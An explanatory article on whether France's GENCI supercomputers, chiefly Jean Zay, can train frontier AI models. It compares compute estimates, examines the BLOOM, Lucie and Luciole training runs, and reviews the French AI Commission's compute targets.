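# Can France's public supercomputers keep pace with frontier AI training?

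## GENCI's machines and the size of a frontier training run

GENCI, the Grand Équipement National de Calcul Intensif, founded in 2007, is the company through which the French state buys supercomputers and lends them to researchers. The state owns 49% of it, the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the national research centre (CNRS) own 20% each, the universities 10% and the computer science institute Inria 1%. Most of its users have traditionally run simulations of climate, plasmas, turbulent flow or proteins. Since 2019 GENCI has also bought machines for artificial intelligence. By 2025, according to its *Annual Report* for that year, AI work accounted for 76% of the hours consumed on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training runs.

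Private companies have meanwhile built far larger machines to train the leading models. Whether France's public machines can still handle a frontier training run, meaning one that produces a model among the most capable in the world at its release, is partly a question of simple arithmetic. People who argue about it tend to get the comparison wrong by a factor of ten or more because they set petaflops against megawatts or chip counts.

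### Three centres

GENCI buys the machines, and three national centres house and run them.

| Machine | Centre | AI chips, end of 2025 | Headline speed (64-bit petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay | IDRIS (CNRS), Orsay, near Paris | 1,456 Nvidia H100; 416 A100; 1,832 V100 | 126 |
| Adastra | CINES (universities), Montpellier | 1,424 AMD MI250X; 112 MI300A | 91 |
| Joliot-Curie | TGCC (CEA), near Paris | 128 Nvidia V100 | 13, after the closure of an older partition in November 2025 |

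The H100 partition of Jean Zay is the part that matters most for training large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures clusters of any make in "H100-equivalents" because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. GENCI paid for the partition out of a €40 million government grant. The French firm Eviden won the contract in March 2024, and the partition opened to ordinary users that October, as GENCI reported in *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024). Most accounts give the date as May 2025, when it was officially inaugurated.

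By AMD's specifications, Adastra's chips together have a little under half the speed of Jean Zay's H100s in the arithmetic used in AI training, and GENCI has confirmed an extension from 112 to 448 chips of the newer type. But Adastra is in Montpellier, far from Jean Zay, and the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so the two do not add up to one bigger machine. IDRIS also hosts Dalia, a small new machine that GENCI (2025) announced as a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, to be doubled by 2026. One rack is equivalent to very roughly 170 H100s.

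Time on these machines is free for users. Public institutes and companies with a French registration number qualify if the research is open and leads to at least one publication by the end of the grant. Grants last a year and are renewable. About 14% of applications come from industry.

The director of IDRIS puts demand for the new capacity at two to three times what is available, while the CNRS puts requests for Jean Zay at nearly five times its capacity. GENCI publishes both figures in the same annual report without reconciling them. By either figure the machine is full, and more than 1,700 projects share it, so a single project can obtain only part of the computing power the whole machine could provide.

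### How to measure a training run

The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For language models a rule of thumb gets it from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter ought to change takes about twice as much work again, so four more. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and then only the active ones count.)

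Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. These estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, takes additional compute.

How long a run takes then depends on the machine:

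duration = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and in a cluster of thousands of chips some part is usually broken. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025, assumes 40%, which seems a fair middle value.

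### Why "126 petaflop/s" misleads

Comparisons usually go wrong over peak speed, because a chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Jean Zay's 126 petaflop/s (126 × 10^15 operations per second) is its peak speed with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the same chip can process many times faster.

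At 64 bits, Jean Zay's H100s supply about 100 of the 126 petaflop/s. At 16 bits, each H100 peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second, so all 1,456 together peak at about 1,400 petaflop/s (1.4 exaflop/s). According to the original announcement, carried by HPCwire (2024), the extension would multiply Jean Zay's capacity by 3.5 in double precision (64-bit) and by 13 in the reduced or mixed precision used for AI.

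Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest known in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues put its speed at 2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 140 times the speed of Jean Zay's H100s on the same measure. Dividing by GENCI's headline figure for Jean Zay gives a ratio of 1,600, but that overstates the gap because the two figures aren't like for like.

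### A run of 10^26 FLOP on Jean Zay

The following calculation is the author's own. It assumes that a single training run uses every H100 in Jean Zay, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

- Effective speed: 1,456 chips × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Output in a year of 31.6 million seconds: about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Time for 10^26 FLOP: about five and a half years

Nobody would start a run that long, because the model and the chips would be obsolete years before it finished. Finishing even in that time would require GENCI to turn away every other user of the partition for the whole period.

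The estimate varies with the assumptions, but the run takes years under all of them. At 50% utilisation it takes 4.4 years, and at 30% it takes 7.3. Adding the older V100s and A100s would raise the theoretical total speed by about a quarter, but the practical gain would be smaller because the faster chips would spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones. The largest reduction in time would come from 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed of an H100. Epoch AI believes the major laboratories now widely use it in training. Even if a team got the full benefit, which is optimistic, the run would take almost three years.

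GENCI grants computing time in GPU-hours. A 10^26 run needs about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, and Jean Zay's H100 partition can provide fewer than 13 million a year. To finish the run within 100 days, a team would need about 29,000 H100s, twenty times as many as Jean Zay has.

Smaller models look quite feasible under the same formula. Training the 70-billion-parameter example above would take the whole partition about four months. The hardware could do it, but the run would be a serious burden on other users.

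### Where the frontier is now

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether 10^26 FLOP was the right yardstick, because companies had mostly stopped publishing the size of their training runs. In early December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a partial answer. Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve, which tracks how well its models compress text after pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). At about the same time, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

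The count includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the web forum LessWrong. However, the word "most" allows for exceptions, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the replies that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Estimates for other companies fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP. The web page *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25. Jean Zay's H100s would need 27 years to train Grok 4 and a little over three to train GPT-5. These outside estimates deserve some suspicion, since McCandlish says people tend to guess too high about Anthropic's models. Still, 10^26 looks like a reasonable round number for a frontier run in 2026, and possibly a generous one.

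Training one good model takes far less computing than a leading company owns, which is better news for a public operator than the size of private data centres would suggest. backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion from the same fact, arguing that governments that hope to control AI by monitoring the very largest clusters will miss smaller machines that can still train a frontier model.

How far apart is easiest to see at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its November update, puts Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at about 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic has since passed it, at 1,037 megawatts. (About four in five of these estimates should lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the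 order of the top two is not certain.)

Megawatts are a poor measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity in November. In June, Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, about 750 times the size of Jean Zay's H100 partition. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

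### What the rest of the computing is for

A company builds such a site for more than a single three-day training run. Before the final run, its researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, model design and settings work. Some large runs fail or disappoint, and the team starts again. After release, answering users also takes computing, and with enough users it can take more than training did. Epoch AI warns against treating a data centre's capacity as the size of a training run, since a site can run many jobs at once or serve several customers.

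Pilz and colleagues found the same surplus in earlier years. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest private machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, and that comparison leaves out the experiments done beforehand. How companies divide their computing among these uses is mostly unknown, though Anthropic has begun to treat it as something the public should see. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of compute as one of three measures.

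Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends the price of Jean Zay's extension about every ten hours.

GENCI would not have to match all of this, because it does not have a hundred million users to serve, but the experiments are harder to do without. A team that has only enough compute for the final run must choose its data and design largely from other people's published results, and get them right the first time. The five and a half years above is therefore a minimum, and a team learning as it goes would realistically need some multiple of that.

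### Growth in steps against growth by the month

The gap is also widening. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. The record for the largest single site has risen faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

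Jean Zay grows only when GENCI buys an extension, which it has done four times since 2019. The latest extension raised its 64-bit performance from 37 to 126 petaflop/s, and its AI performance by much more. When the new H100 partition opened in October 2024, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's records had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, some 70 times as many as Jean Zay. Two years later the ratio is about 750, because the largest sites have kept growing. Had Jean Zay's H100 partition grown at the nine-month pace, it would now equal nearly 11,000 H100s.

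Dalia increases IDRIS's computing capacity by perhaps a tenth. The oldest parts of Jean Zay date from 2019 and need replacing, but the CNRS describes the budgetary context as "highly uncertain". GENCI's next big machine, Alice Recoque, should enter production at the end of 2027.

Public supercomputers are falling behind private ones outside France too. Pilz and colleagues found that governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer capacity in their data in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The speed of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates hold, the ratio of private to public speed will double every two years. El Capitan, which belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory and was the largest public machine they knew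 of, had only 22% of the speed of Colossus.

Their data cover just 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the shift is large enough that this is not a serious weakness. The data probably overstate the public share, because governments announce their machines and companies often do not. A more recent count by Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips. It does not single out the public sector, but it points in the same direction. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

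### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

Whether GENCI can keep pace depends on what it is compared with, and people who disagree often have different comparisons in mind.

A research infrastructure seems to have little reason to match the largest private cluster. Much of such a site's work is serving paying customers, which is not GENCI's job. Matching it would take about 750 times the present H100 partition today, and twice that in seven months if the trend continues. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware alone for the first Colossus cost $7 billion, and Colossus 2 has several times its capacity.

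A more modest aim is to train a model of recent frontier quality. On the figures above, that would take roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days, plus whatever the experiments need. Jean Zay is too small by a factor of twenty or more, but a government could in principle buy a machine large enough. However, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, so a machine that takes three years to procure has to be sized for the frontier at the end of that period. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the compute used to train the models people actually use has not fully kept up with that growth, which would mean the requirement is rising more slowly than that rate implies.

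The last aim is to give researchers enough computing to study such models by running them, examining their internals, modifying them and training smaller ones to test ideas. The relevant measure here is how many good projects go without computing time, not how GENCI's machines compare with the largest cluster. Requests are two to five times capacity, so the shortfall is a factor of a few, not hundreds. One of the first projects on Dalia, a machine of 72 chips, is an example of such research. A team at Inria Paris is fitting open French language models of up to 24 billion parameters with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into parts a person can interpret. GENCI scheduled three months for the project.

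## What BLOOM, Lucie and Luciole show about training on Jean Zay

Researchers have trained several language models from scratch on Jean Zay, and three cases have enough detail to check this arithmetic against real runs: BLOOM in 2022, Lucie in January 2025, and the Luciole family, complete by mid-2026. Between BLOOM and Luciole, the 16-bit speed of Jean Zay's best partition rose elevenfold with the move from A100s to H100s. The largest of these runs grew less than twofold, while frontier runs grew about fortyfold. Most of the gap between the growth in Jean Zay's speed and the growth in these runs comes from how much of the machine each project received.

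| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 A100 | 1.08 million | 3.9 × 10^23 | 32% |
| Lucie-7B | 6.7 billion | 3.1 trillion | 512 H100 | 550,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Luciole-1B | 1.3 billion | 5 trillion | 128–256 H100 | 42,000 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 26% |
| Luciole-8B | 8.1 billion | 5 trillion | 128–256 H100 | 237,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 29% |
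| Luciole-23B | 23.2 billion | 5 trillion (assumed) | – | 680,000 (estimate) | 7 × 10^23 (estimate) | 29% (assumed) |

The last two columns are the author's calculations. For the Luciole-23B row, the author assumed that the model was trained on as many tokens as the smaller Luciole models and as efficiently as the 8B model.

### BLOOM

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. The CNRS and GENCI gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. At the time, a few companies built nearly all models of that size and kept most of them closed. The BigScience paper, *BLOOM* (2022), presents the model's open release as a step towards wider access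 to the technology.

The BLOOM team trained on 384 A100s for about three and a half months and kept another 32 in reserve, using all 416 of Jean Zay's A100s. One or two chips failed in a typical week, so the team saved its progress every three hours to limit how much work a failure could erase. A pilot model of 104 billion parameters had been numerically unstable on Jean Zay's V100s, and adding more V100s would not have fixed this. The A100s did, because they could compute in bfloat16, which handles a much wider range of values than the 16-bit format available on the V100s.

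BLOOM was close to the frontier in training compute but further from it in quality. Its training took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's and about 15% of what Google used for PaLM, the largest run published by then. In the BigScience paper's results on HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford, BLOOM was roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind newer models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's OPT.

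Covering 46 languages caused some of that shortfall. Much of the rest probably came from training too large a model on too little data. BLOOM saw about two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in March 2022 that around twenty makes better use of the same compute. By that rule, BLOOM's compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper appeared less than three weeks after BLOOM's training had begun. Within a year, Meta's LLaMA-13B had beaten GPT-3 on most tests with about a fifth of BLOOM's compute. The BLOOM team used Jean Zay well, but much of its effort went into a model too large for its training data.

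Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) put the electricity used by BLOOM's final training run at 433 megawatt-hours. All of BigScience's computing used 1,163 megawatt-hours, about 2.7 times as much, with the difference going to experiments and smaller models. The final run's electricity produced about 25 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or about 50 including idle power and the manufacture of the hardware. These emissions were low largely because French electricity is mostly nuclear.

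### Lucie-7B and its chatbot

Lucie-7B is much smaller than BLOOM. Linagora, a French open-source software company, led the work for OpenLLM France, a consortium with funding from the public investment bank BPI France. French and English each made up about a third of the training text, and the consortium released the data as well as the model. The consortium acknowledges that using only data it can share openly "may impact model performance".

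Lucie's computing time came from the trial phase of Jean Zay's latest extension. According to GENCI, each new machine opens with such a phase, called the Grands Challenges, in which a few teams get a very large share of the machine and put up with its instabilities. Ten projects used 3.8 million H100-hours in this trial. Lucie used about 550,000 of them and ran on 512 chips, more than a third of the partition.

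Those hours produced surprisingly little training, since at full speed the chips could have done about sixteen times as much arithmetic as the model required. The total may include restarts, tests and stalls, which would be unsurprising on a machine still in its trial phase, but this is a guess. The same group later trained Luciole-8B, which needed twice the arithmetic, in less than half the hours.

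Lucie performed worse than the best small models of its day. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on another family of French and English models, compares models of similar size. Its own 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Lucie-7B on French tasks and matched Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had released six months before Lucie. Meta used about six times Lucie's compute, which plausibly explains part of the gap. But the Gaperon model matched Llama in French after training on at most 4 trillion tokens, or about a quarter of Meta's compute. In English, it still trailed most models whose training data is not public. For French in particular, the choice of data seems to make up for much of the shortfall in compute.

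Linagora opened a public test version of its Lucie chatbot on 23 January 2025 and took it down two days later. CNN's Jack Guy reported in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* that it had botched simple sums and recommended cow's eggs as food. Linagora said it had been carried away by its own enthusiasm and had released Lucie "prematurely". It described the model as an early-stage academic research project and said it should have explained the limitations more clearly.

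Two deputies of the Rassemblement National, an opposition party, submitted written questions to the government that were published on 4 February. Lionel Tivoli, in *Intelligence artificielle*, called the project a waste of public money and asked whether the state would end its partnerships with the company. Alexandre Sabatou, in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, considered the errors normal for a system in testing but complained of left-wing bias in the answers. The National Assembly's 2025 records show no government reply to either question.

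A shortage of computing probably explains very little of the embarrassment over Lucie. A model learns to answer sensibly, and not to play along with a silly premise, mostly in post-training, and Lucie's chat version had received only a light round of it. Post-training takes a lot of skilled work and good example data, but not much machine time. For the later Luciole-8B assistant, OpenLLM France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* lists the number of examples in each phase and their maximum length. Even if every example had been that long, post-training would have added only about 6% to the compute used for the original training. Linagora could have done that much in January 2025. It could also have delayed the release or put a clearer warning on the page.

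Compute matters somewhat, because small models trained on more text tend to know more and calculate better, and post-training cannot supply much knowledge that the base model lacks. Luciole-8B had more compute and fuller post-training than Lucie, so comparing the two models doesn't separate the effects of compute and post-training. Its developers still warn that it invents facts and needs further training for mathematics. With more funding, Lucie might have made fewer mistakes, but any model of that size would have made some, and thousands of people were looking for them.

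The computing for Lucie cost a modest sum, roughly €350,000 in hardware. That estimate spreads the €40 million grant behind the H100 partition over five years of full use, which comes to about €0.60 per chip-hour before electricity and staff. Lucie's weights, intermediate versions and training data stayed public after the chatbot closed. Whether the money was wasted depends on how many people use them, which can't be judged from the chatbot's two days online.

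### Luciole

OpenLLM France trained its next models in three sizes. GENCI's annual report gives the range as 1 to 15 billion parameters, but the consortium's own list goes up to 23 billion. About 30% of the training text for all three was in French.

OpenLLM France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* and *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* describe similar runs. Each model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens using 128 to 256 H100s. The 8B run took five or six weeks and used about 2% of the H100 partition's annual capacity. Its utilisation was 29%, below the 40% assumed in the frontier calculation, so real projects on Jean Zay may get somewhat less computation from their GPU hours than that calculation suggests.

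Luciole-23B has about an eighth of BLOOM's parameters but, if it saw the same 5 trillion tokens, used roughly 1.8 times the training compute. It should also be the better model for the compute used, since it was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, compared with BLOOM's two. That is far beyond DeepMind's ratio of twenty, but developers now often train small models well past that point because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Luciole-23B is still further behind the frontier than BLOOM was. It used less than a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, while BLOOM used about a seventh of the compute of the largest published run of its time.

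Published results for the family are encouraging within its class. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know about France, gives these overall scores:

| Model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B-Instruct | 23.2 billion | 75.6 |
| Luciole-8B-Instruct | 8.1 billion | 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B (Google, raw model) | 5.1 billion | 52.0 |
| Luciole-1B-Instruct | 1.3 billion | 44.9 |

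The 23B model used nearly three times as much compute as the 8B and scored about five points higher overall, but its scores on the component tests ranged from 37 to 99. A model trained on French text should do especially well on knowledge of France, so these scores are weak evidence about reasoning or programming.

The evidence on Luciole's general ability comes mainly from its developers, OpenLLM France. They rate the 8B assistant as comparable with other open models of its size and close to Alibaba's Qwen3 at following instructions. They also report that it does better in French than most open multilingual rivals, even though nearly all of its post-training was in English. If these results hold up, they are good for the money, because Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Luciole used. But they are results for small models, and the strongest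 systems of 2026 are much more capable. Nothing in Luciole's scores suggests that clever use of a small computing allocation closes that gap.

### What one project can obtain

BigScience could train near the frontier partly because it had all of Jean Zay's newest partition. A project that used all of the machine's current H100s for 118 days, as long as BLOOM's training took, could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is fifteen times BLOOM's total and about 6% of a frontier run. Luciole's base models were trained on at most 256 of the 1,456 H100s.

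GENCI grants time in three ways:

- Dynamic allocations are for smaller projects. Researchers can apply at any time of year, and so can doctoral and master's students.
- Regular allocations are for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours. GENCI opens applications twice a year, reserves them for research staff and puts each through a scientific and technical review.
- Strategic allocations date from 2024 and apply only to the latest extension of Jean Zay. They provide hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over two or three months, for very large projects that GENCI considers important to national sovereignty.

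In 2025, GENCI had not yet settled how to select projects for the strategic route, so it tested the route on six that had applied for regular allocations. These included Luciole and a project from pyannoteAI, a start-up whose software detects who is speaking in a recording. Its model is due to go into the French state's video-conferencing tool.

Projects outside the strategic route can also receive large totals. One Inria project on AI agents that learn by exploring has 2 million GPU-hours across Jean Zay and Adastra. A strategic allocation differs mainly in being used over a shorter period, which matters a great deal for training a large model. If the same hours were spread over a year, the project would use fewer GPUs at once, possibly too few to hold the model and its training data in memory, and training would finish months later.

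Take a strategic allocation of 500,000 H100-hours. At 40% utilisation it yields

500,000 × 3,600 seconds × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about 0.7% of a 10^26 run. Over three months it would occupy around 230 chips. The compute is enough to train a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is what Meta did for Llama-3.1-8B in 2024. At Luciole's utilisation the yield falls to about 5 × 10^23. A frontier run would need some 140 such allocations, and the H100 partition could supply only 25 a year even if it did nothing else.

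Most users have quite different goals from the teams behind BLOOM, Lucie and Luciole. Dragon LLM, a French company, for example, used 50,000 H100-hours plus some time on older chips to adapt five existing models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to financial work. Starting from existing models let it work at a size it could not have trained from scratch with that much computing time, but it also left the company dependent on foreign developers such as Meta and Alibaba to keep releasing their models.

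### How scarce the time is

The CNRS estimates demand for Jean Zay at nearly five times capacity, and the director of IDRIS estimates it at two to three times. Both figures are hard to reconcile with GENCI's annual report, in which Marjorie Bertolus, who chairs the assessment committee, writes that the vast majority of requests were met.

All three statements could be true, though the explanations here are inferences. Bertolus is probably counting requests, while the other two figures probably measure hours. Small requests are numerous and easy to satisfy, so a committee can approve nearly all applicants and still refuse most of the requested hours by cutting the large requests. Her remark also covers all three centres and their ordinary processors, while the excess demand is for GPUs. The two higher figures may differ because one covers the whole machine and the other only its newest part.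 The wording could also explain some of the difference, since the IDRIS director wrote "two to three times higher" than capacity, which literally means three to four times capacity.

National totals give a rough check. Applicants asked for 171 million GPU-hours in 2025. The three centres have about 5,400 AI chips, which would provide 47 million hours if they all ran without a break for a year. Requests were therefore about 3.6 times the maximum capacity, which falls between the two estimates. The ratio is approximate because GENCI states some of its totals in V100-equivalent hours, and an hour on an H100 is worth several on a V100. Counting each of Adastra's MI250X chips as two GPUs, as some systems do, would lower it to 2.9.

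If GENCI trims allocations to fit the available hours, a climate group that receives a third of the hours it requested can run a third of its simulations and publish those, but a team training a language model has to redesign the model. Under DeepMind's rule, a third of the compute means cutting both the parameters and the training text by a factor of about 1.7, so the team needs to know its allocation before it starts training.

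## The French AI Commission's compute targets and what became of them

The French government foresaw the shortage of computing power. In September 2023 the prime minister set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of fifteen experts led by Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission delivered its report, *AI* (2024), to President Emmanuel Macron the following March. The report recommended €5 billion of public spending a year for five years, and its section 2.2.2 set a computing target of 30,000 H100-equivalents. The commission badly underestimated how much computing a leading model would need, and the state seems to have followed only part of its advice.

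### What the commission wanted

The commission wanted France and Europe to become a major hub of computing power, with three aims:

- to provide public computing power for sensitive uses, such as tax, healthcare and justice;
- to give AI start-ups affordable computing for research and development;
- to be able to train and run the most advanced models on European soil.

The commission wanted public supercomputers to serve sensitive uses, research and start-ups. Users who contributed to open research would continue to get free computing time, as they already did at GENCI. The commission left everything else to private data centres, which the state would attract but not own. In effect, that included training the most advanced models, and the commission never asked GENCI to keep pace with frontier training.

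Under the heading of Recommendation 14, "Make France a major center of computing power", it proposed four main instruments:

- The state and its European partners should speed up their exascale supercomputers, machines that perform at least 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic.
- French AI companies should buy computing as a group in the short term.
- A call for tenders should bring new computing centres to Europe. The public side would guarantee that their capacity found users, and would help with permits and grid connections. Suppliers from outside Europe could bid.
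- Companies renting computing for research and development should receive a tax credit, provided the machines were in France. The commission meant this to draw data centres into the country more than to make computing cheaper.

### How it arrived at 30,000 chips

The commission wanted France to have enough private computing by 2026 for three groups of companies. It gives a number of chips for each type of company and a national total, and multiplying them out reproduces the total exactly:

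| Type of company | Companies | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains foundation models | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Adapts models to special purposes | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Only uses models | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Companies in the top two rows would use half their chips for training and half for inference (running a finished model for its users). The three equal subtotals suggest that the commission picked convenient round numbers, which is reasonable when nobody knows the demand. The commission also justified the figure of 30,000 chips on the grounds that it was 3% of Nvidia's forecast production for 2024, and France accounts for about 3% of world GDP.

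The target excludes the needs of digital giants. The commission wrote that one or two computing centres for a single such company could easily double the number. It also noted that Meta planned to buy 300,000 H100s or equivalents in 2024, ten times the target for all of France.

The chapter's figures for computing speed and power can mislead. The commission equated its 30,000 chips with "almost 2 exaflops", which is their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training, they would reach about 30 exaflops. The commission also put their power at 21 megawatts, which is 30,000 times the H100's 700-watt rating and leaves out the rest of the servers and the cooling. The policy note *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) puts the 20,000 A100s that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 at 15–20 megawatts, about twice what the chips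 alone would draw. At that ratio, a site for the French target would have needed about 40 megawatts.

### Checking the estimate against real models

The commission based its estimate for model developers on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023. It estimated that training the three versions had taken the equivalent of 100 H100s for just over four months. It thought the next generation would probably need ten times as much computing, and so 1,000 chips for training.

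Meta published enough about Llama 2 to check this. The three versions have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained each on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, that makes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. By the author's calculation, 100 H100s would need:

- 126 days, or just over four months, at 100% of their 16-bit peak speed
- 315 days, or just over ten months, at 40% utilisation

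So the commission's duration requires a utilisation that no real run achieves. Meta's own accounts support the longer figure. Meta reported about 2.3 million A100 GPU-hours for the three models. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so the same work would take 100 H100s about ten months.

The mistake may come from Nvidia's data sheet, though this is a guess. The sheet lists a 16-bit speed of nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second for the H100, but that applies only to a special kind of calculation in which half the numbers are zero. Assuming 50% utilisation of that figure gives four months.

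The forecast of tenfold growth was a bigger problem than the 2.5-fold error. Llama 2 was a leading open model but well short of the frontier. Doan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twenty times the total for the three Llama 2 models. The commission's "next generation" would therefore have needed less computing than a model trained two years earlier. In July 2024, four months after the report, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 35 times the Llama 2 total, on 16,000 H100s.

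The durations in this table are the author's calculations and assume 40% utilisation, with all the chips in one cluster.

| Training run | FLOP | On 1,000 H100s | On 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, three versions | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1 month | 1 day |
| The commission's next generation | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10 months | 11 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 years | 20 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 years | 37 days |
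| Frontier run in 2026 | 10^26 | 8 years | 97 days |

The national target turned out to be about the size of the cluster one company needs for a single frontier run, but the commission had meant to spread it over 1,055 companies. The five model developers among them would have had 5,000 training chips in total. Even pooled, those chips would have taken 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The commission did call its figures short-term projections and warn that demand was growing fast. A thousand H100s are plenty for training many useful models. At the utilisation OpenLLM France achieved on Jean Zay, they could train Luciole-8B in about ten days. The target was suitable for small and medium-sized models, but the commission had also promised the ability to train the most advanced ones.

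In February 2025, Doan and colleagues started from nearly the same aim as the commission, at least five French or European companies developing frontier models, but set a much larger target. They wanted France to host 10% as much AI computing as the United States, in line with its relative GDP, and estimated that this would require 5–6 gigawatts by 2028 and cost €250–300 billion. That is about 250 times the commission's 21 megawatts, or perhaps 130 times once servers and cooling are added to the commission's figure. Most of the difference arises because Doan and colleagues expected AI to be used throughout the economy and sized their target mainly for inference, so theirs isn't an estimate of what five model developers need either.

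### Little scrutiny in Parliament

The commission's chairs appeared before members of both houses on 26 March 2024, two weeks after handing in the report. OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, hosted the hearing with the Senate's foresight delegation. OPECST's chair, Stéphane Piednoir, opened by asking whether France needed its own computing infrastructure or could rely on private, possibly foreign, suppliers. The transcript, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), contains no direct answer.

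Senator Arnaud Bazin asked what share of the proposed investment should go to computing and data storage, how public and private money would fit together, and how France could build such capacity quickly. Bouverot replied that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told her that ChatGPT's success forced the company to ask Microsoft for another supercomputer immediately. Bouverot concluded, without specifying a share or a sum, that it was essential to give French and European researchers and companies access to a lot of computing, while also pursuing open source, shared capacity and more economical models.

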